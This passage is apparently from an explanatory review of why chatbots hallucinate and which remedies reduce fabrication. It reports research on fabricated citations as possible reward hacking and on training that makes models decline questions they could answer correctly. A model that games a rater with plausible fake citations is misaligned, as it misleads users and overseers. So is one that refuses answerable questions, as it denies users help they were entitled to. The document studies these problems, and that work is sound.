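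The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but its effect on chatbots is harder to establish. Leaderboards influence models indirectly, through the developers who train them, and those developers can also look at error rates. The link is more direct when accuracy is itself the reward, as it can be in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training gives full reward for a lucky guess and none for an abstention, so it should make abstentions rarer. The survey of tests cannot show how far a habit learned on mathematics problems carries over to questions about birthdays.

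### Can a model tell that it lacks an answer?

Rewards can teach a model to abstain on questions it would get wrong only if something inside the model distinguishes those questions from the others. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that it can make this distinction. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, it answered only 37% of the questions by default, and 43% of those answers were right. When the prompt told it to make a best guess, it answered nearly all of them. The share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, which means the model had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

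Kadavath and colleagues had tried to train this ability directly by adding a small output to their models that predicted, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. It worked well on the kind of question used in training. After training on trivia, it could still partly separate the arithmetic and code problems the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these problems. The predicted probability also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

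Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic chatbot. They found a group of features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) that promote a reply such as "I can't answer that" and are active by default when a user asks a question. Recognising a familiar name suppresses these features, so the model named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

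This suggests that a hallucination can arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar internal signals in Google's Gemma models and showed that they affect behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made a model refuse questions about people it could describe, and strengthening the "known" signal made it invent details about people it couldn't. The researchers found these signals in the base model, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing ability to recognise names with a new habit of declining, which is evidence against the view that it only teaches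 models to guess.

The connection is often too weak, however. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: questions with no definite answer, reading questions whose passage lacks the answer, and questions that require several facts, some with a supporting document removed. Before the model had written anything, they compared its raw scores for possible first words:

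$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the score for token $t$ after question $x$, $A$ contains tokens that begin an abstention and $C$ contains all others. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was positive or zero for 27% of the unanswerable questions, meaning the models were about to answer them. This share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

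Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to test which ones the decision to answer or abstain depended on. A median of 5% of the components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which often failed to reverse the decision. Making the abstaining components up to three times as strong reduced unwarranted answers but also made the models decline more questions that they should have answered.

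The components held more information than the models were using. A small classifier that read the components' activity made the right choice about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. It also cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The same kind of classifier gained almost nothing from reading a random selection of other components.

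On these questions, then, the models fail partly because they don't use information they have, not only because they lack it. But these questions are unanswerable, whereas a question like what PGGB means has an answer that the model has not learned. The study also included no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training strengthened the tendency to answer or merely failed to remove it.

### Invented citations before and after post-training

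Naboulsi (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. A made-up reference could be an example, since it looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before querying any model.

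The 900 questions covered US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no genuine source to cite. The main experiment used three families of open models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family had four versions: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training with DPO, and the final release. Naboulsi later added three models, including two with 72 billion parameters.

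For the rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. With the three extra models included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Part of the reason is that base models seldom cite anything, so their low rate is not a sign of caution. The 13-billion-parameter base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, and its final release did so in 76%.

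Most of the rise in fabricated citations came before any training on human preferences. Across all the questions, the odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after preference training with DPO. They stayed at 17 times in the final releases, even though the last stage for two of the three families was reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This fits Schulman's concern about fine-tuning better than the view that raters or accuracy scores are the main cause.

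Naboulsi also tested the same models with different prompts. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the share of answers containing a fabrication from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length alone can't explain the effect. In the three original base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to below 1%, mostly because they stopped citing. But in Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added base models, it rose from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi has no explanation for this.

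Naboulsi's main prediction failed. It was that post-training would raise fabrication most for rarely cited works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it and so should be most likely to invent one. The rise was not significantly steeper for these works than for well-known ones. The original 12 models gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly smaller for rarely cited works.

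Naboulsi also tested whether a careless rater would reward the behaviour, using a simple scorer that rated answers on the number, format and apparent plausibility of their citations but never checked whether the citations existed. The final release outscored the base model in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scorer was rewarding quantity. It was trained on a mixture of base and post-trained answers instead of real raters' choices, so the result illustrates how a reward could go wrong but isn't evidence that one did.

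The exact rates are also uncertain, because a language model with web search did much of the checking. In a test against Naboulsi's own labels, about a fifth of the citations it marked as fabricated were real. The large differences between base and post-trained models are more reliable than the percentages.

The cause remains unproved, because Naboulsi compared finished models and never varied the reward used to train them. Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two, and if it can't recall real ones, it may invent them even if no reward favoured fake citations.

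## Which remedies reduce fabrication, and what do they cost?

Developers can score chatbots differently, train them to abstain, let them retrieve documents, or check their answers before users see them. Each of these methods reduces errors in experiments. Chatbots that abstain more usually also give fewer right answers, because no model can pick out exactly the questions it would get wrong. Retrieval can add right answers, but models often misreport the documents they find.

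### Penalties for wrong answers

Accuracy tests reward guessing, and the classic correction is to deduct points for errors. The earlier calculation used a penalty of 1. With a penalty of $L$, and abstentions still scoring 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)L$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$ the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain.

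A model can't adjust to an undisclosed penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rules in the question itself. For example, the rules might give 75% credit for abstaining, which creates the same threshold as $L = 3$. The same model could then guess in a quiz and abstain where mistakes have serious consequences.

They tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the two-answer check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

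| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rubric | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models but raises their scores under both open rubrics. The middle column slightly overstates the check's benefit, though. Under the rubric with no penalty, models are instructed never to abstain, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore does not come from abstaining.

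Even without the check, telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models didn't adjust enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess when someone asks it a question without stating a threshold.

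A developer could instead put the payoffs in the chatbot's standing instructions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that combines a request for a confidence estimate, a score of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring, answering beats abstaining on average only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right. On PopQA, a set of questions emphasising little-known facts, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from about 52 per 100 questions to 20, and its right answers fell from 45 to 36. Just telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B answered almost none.

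### Training a model to say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a way to teach abstention during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers first identified the training questions the model got wrong. In the main version, they kept the correct answers and added a statement of whether the model was sure. In a variant, they replaced the answers the model didn't know with refusals, and later studies mostly use a version of this variant. It directly addresses Schulman's concern, since the examples no longer train the model to state facts it doesn't know.

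However, a model can also learn to decline questions it could have answered correctly. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B using NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Wrong answers on that set fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, but right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%. On multiple-choice science questions, which were not part of the training, the original model answered 82% correctly. The retrained model declined 88% of them and answered 10% correctly.

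Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own current answers instead of a fixed set of labels. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value for "I don't know". With that value set to 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers on medical exam questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

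The model thus lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its score per 100 questions would rise only from 35 to 38, a difference too small to be good evidence of improvement on a test set of about 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points, it would rise from −30 to 17. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, decline every question.

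In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 reduced accuracy much less. Across four sets of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. (They call the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate, but it is an error rate.) The loss is larger when compared with the same training used to reward accuracy alone, which raised right answers to 36.7%, nearly 6 points higher than when the model learned to abstain.

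### Why models learn to abstain too much

The studies by Wei, Jha and Gao all use a type of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. Gao and colleagues found that this can lead to what they call an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, whatever the exact reward, so the model learns to abstain more on all questions. Once it abstains every time, all the answers in a group score the same, so learning stops.

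Their remedy rewards an abstention only if none of the sampled answers to that question is right. Otherwise, the abstention scores as badly as an error. A first stage of training rewards only accuracy, on half the data, so the model learns to answer what it can before it learns to decline the rest. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, with scores per 100 questions calculated for penalties of 1 and 3.

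| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −17 | −127 |
| *R-Tuning* | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 | 6 | −30 |
| Accuracy reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 13 | −75 |
| Rewards of 1, 0, −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26 | −7 |

Gao and colleagues report that their method reduces errors while improving accuracy, which is true relative to prompting, but accuracy training gets 13.6 points more right. Their method does best when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and the simpler rewards do better once the penalty exceeds 1.5. This makes sense because their reward discourages abstaining even on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right one time in five, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 83% of the time, and the reward then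 punishes abstaining.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, give a more general reason why error penalties can silence a model. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v$ the log-odds of answering, and $q$ the chance that its answer is right. Training then pushes $v$ in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,q - (1-q)L - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score from answering. The last is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, whose log-odds were $v_0$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies all of these terms and approaches zero as the model stops answering. A model doesn't decide about each question separately, so if answering loses points on average, the hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones. Once it has nearly stopped answering, the reward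 for right answers and the penalty for drifting have almost no effect.

Che and colleagues saw this happen in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which is good evidence that those questions caused the drop. They had chosen training questions on which always answering would lose points, which may not be true of other developers' data.

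Their solution is not to offer abstention during training at all. The model answers every question, and training also produces a confidence $c$ for each answer. The reward is

$$\alpha y + 1 - (y - c)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence, since its expected value is best when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. On its own it would also reward giving a hopeless answer to a hard question with zero confidence, and a weight $\alpha$ above 1 prevents this.

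After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In the small Qwen model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The developer can set a higher threshold for elevator capacities than for acronyms without retraining the model. However, confidence was read from the model's internal state, and the experiments didn't test whether the model could learn to state it in words.

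### Looking things up

A model that lacks a fact can only guess or abstain, but with a search engine it may find the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system picks out relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If a user asks when the court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can read the year from a database record instead of relying on memory.

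OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early systems that combined retrieval with human feedback. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, searched the web through a text browser and cited the passages it had collected. GopherCite backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters found 80% of its answers to a set of NaturalQuestions plausible and supported. When it skipped the third of questions it was least sure about, that rose to 90% of the answers it gave. Citations also help keep raters from rewarding answers that merely sound right, since raters can check a claim against the quoted passage.

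Models with retrieval still answer questions when they don't know the answer. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B retrieved documents, its right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers stayed at about 54% because it abstained less. Adding abstention training cut wrong answers to 18.8% and raised right answers to 44.4%, a better result than either remedy achieved alone.

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in spring 2024, after one vendor promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". They registered just over 200 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62%, and the rest were split about evenly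 between accurate and hallucinated.

These tools seldom made up a case. More often they cited a real source that didn't support the claim, which Magesh and colleagues call a "misgrounded" answer. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Misgrounded citations are harder to catch than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the source, not just check that it exists.

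In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in newer models. Their test has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-up questions. Models are told to cite sources for factual claims, and another model then checks the claims against the full text where it can. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, or the share of whole responses that fail for coding. Web search reduced the average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but Claude's rate on coding rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's on legal questions.

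Search was much better at preventing bad references than unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search helped less with unsupported claims partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results. The questions are deliberately hard and the models date from late 2025, so these rates probably overstate the problem for current chatbots in ordinary use.

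### Checking an answer by asking again

A guess tends to change when a model answers again, and several methods use this to detect fabrication without looking anything up. SelfCheckGPT (2023), by Potsawee Manakul and colleagues, samples several further responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the first. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced the same year, groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It then calculates

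$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k)\log P(C_k),$$

where $P(C_k)$ is the probability of meaning $C_k$. If every sample means the same, $H$ is zero. It rises as the answers spread over more meanings, and the system can abstain above some cut-off.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. A more serious limitation is that consistent answers can be wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception about cracking knuckles will repeat it in every sample. The two-answer check missed some of GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA, and more samples would catch only the errors that vary from one sample to the next.

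Training can also make majority voting less useful. Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over more samples steadily reduced errors in the original Llama model, but helped much less after fine-tuning for accuracy alone.

It also helps to check an answer in a new conversation, away from the text that produced it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models often began with a wrong yes or no and then invented a justification, such as false factors. Given the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. A next-word predictor continues the text in front of it, and after a wrong answer the most natural continuation is an argument for that answer. Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect across turns, where 3–20% of the incorrect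 references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation.

### Rewarding factual answers

Preference training can make a model more accurate if it ranks answers by estimated accuracy instead of raters' impressions. In FactTune (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues sampled several long answers from a model, split them into claims and estimated how many were true. One version checked the claims against Wikipedia, and another used the consistency of the model's own answers. They then trained the model to prefer the more accurate answer in each pair. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies than Llama 2's chat version, and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions.

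FLAME (2024), by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, also changes supervised fine-tuning. For requests that call for facts, it uses the model's own answers as examples instead of human-written ones, so that the examples contain fewer facts the model hasn't learned.

A model can improve its share of true claims by saying less. To discourage this, Xilun Chen and colleagues used a reward that also counts detail and relevance in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). Across six tests, the share of false claims fell by 23 percentage points on average, while the answers became 23% more detailed. None of these three methods directly rewards a model for declining to answer, so a model could learn to fill a biography with safer claims and still guess when someone asks for the person's birthday.
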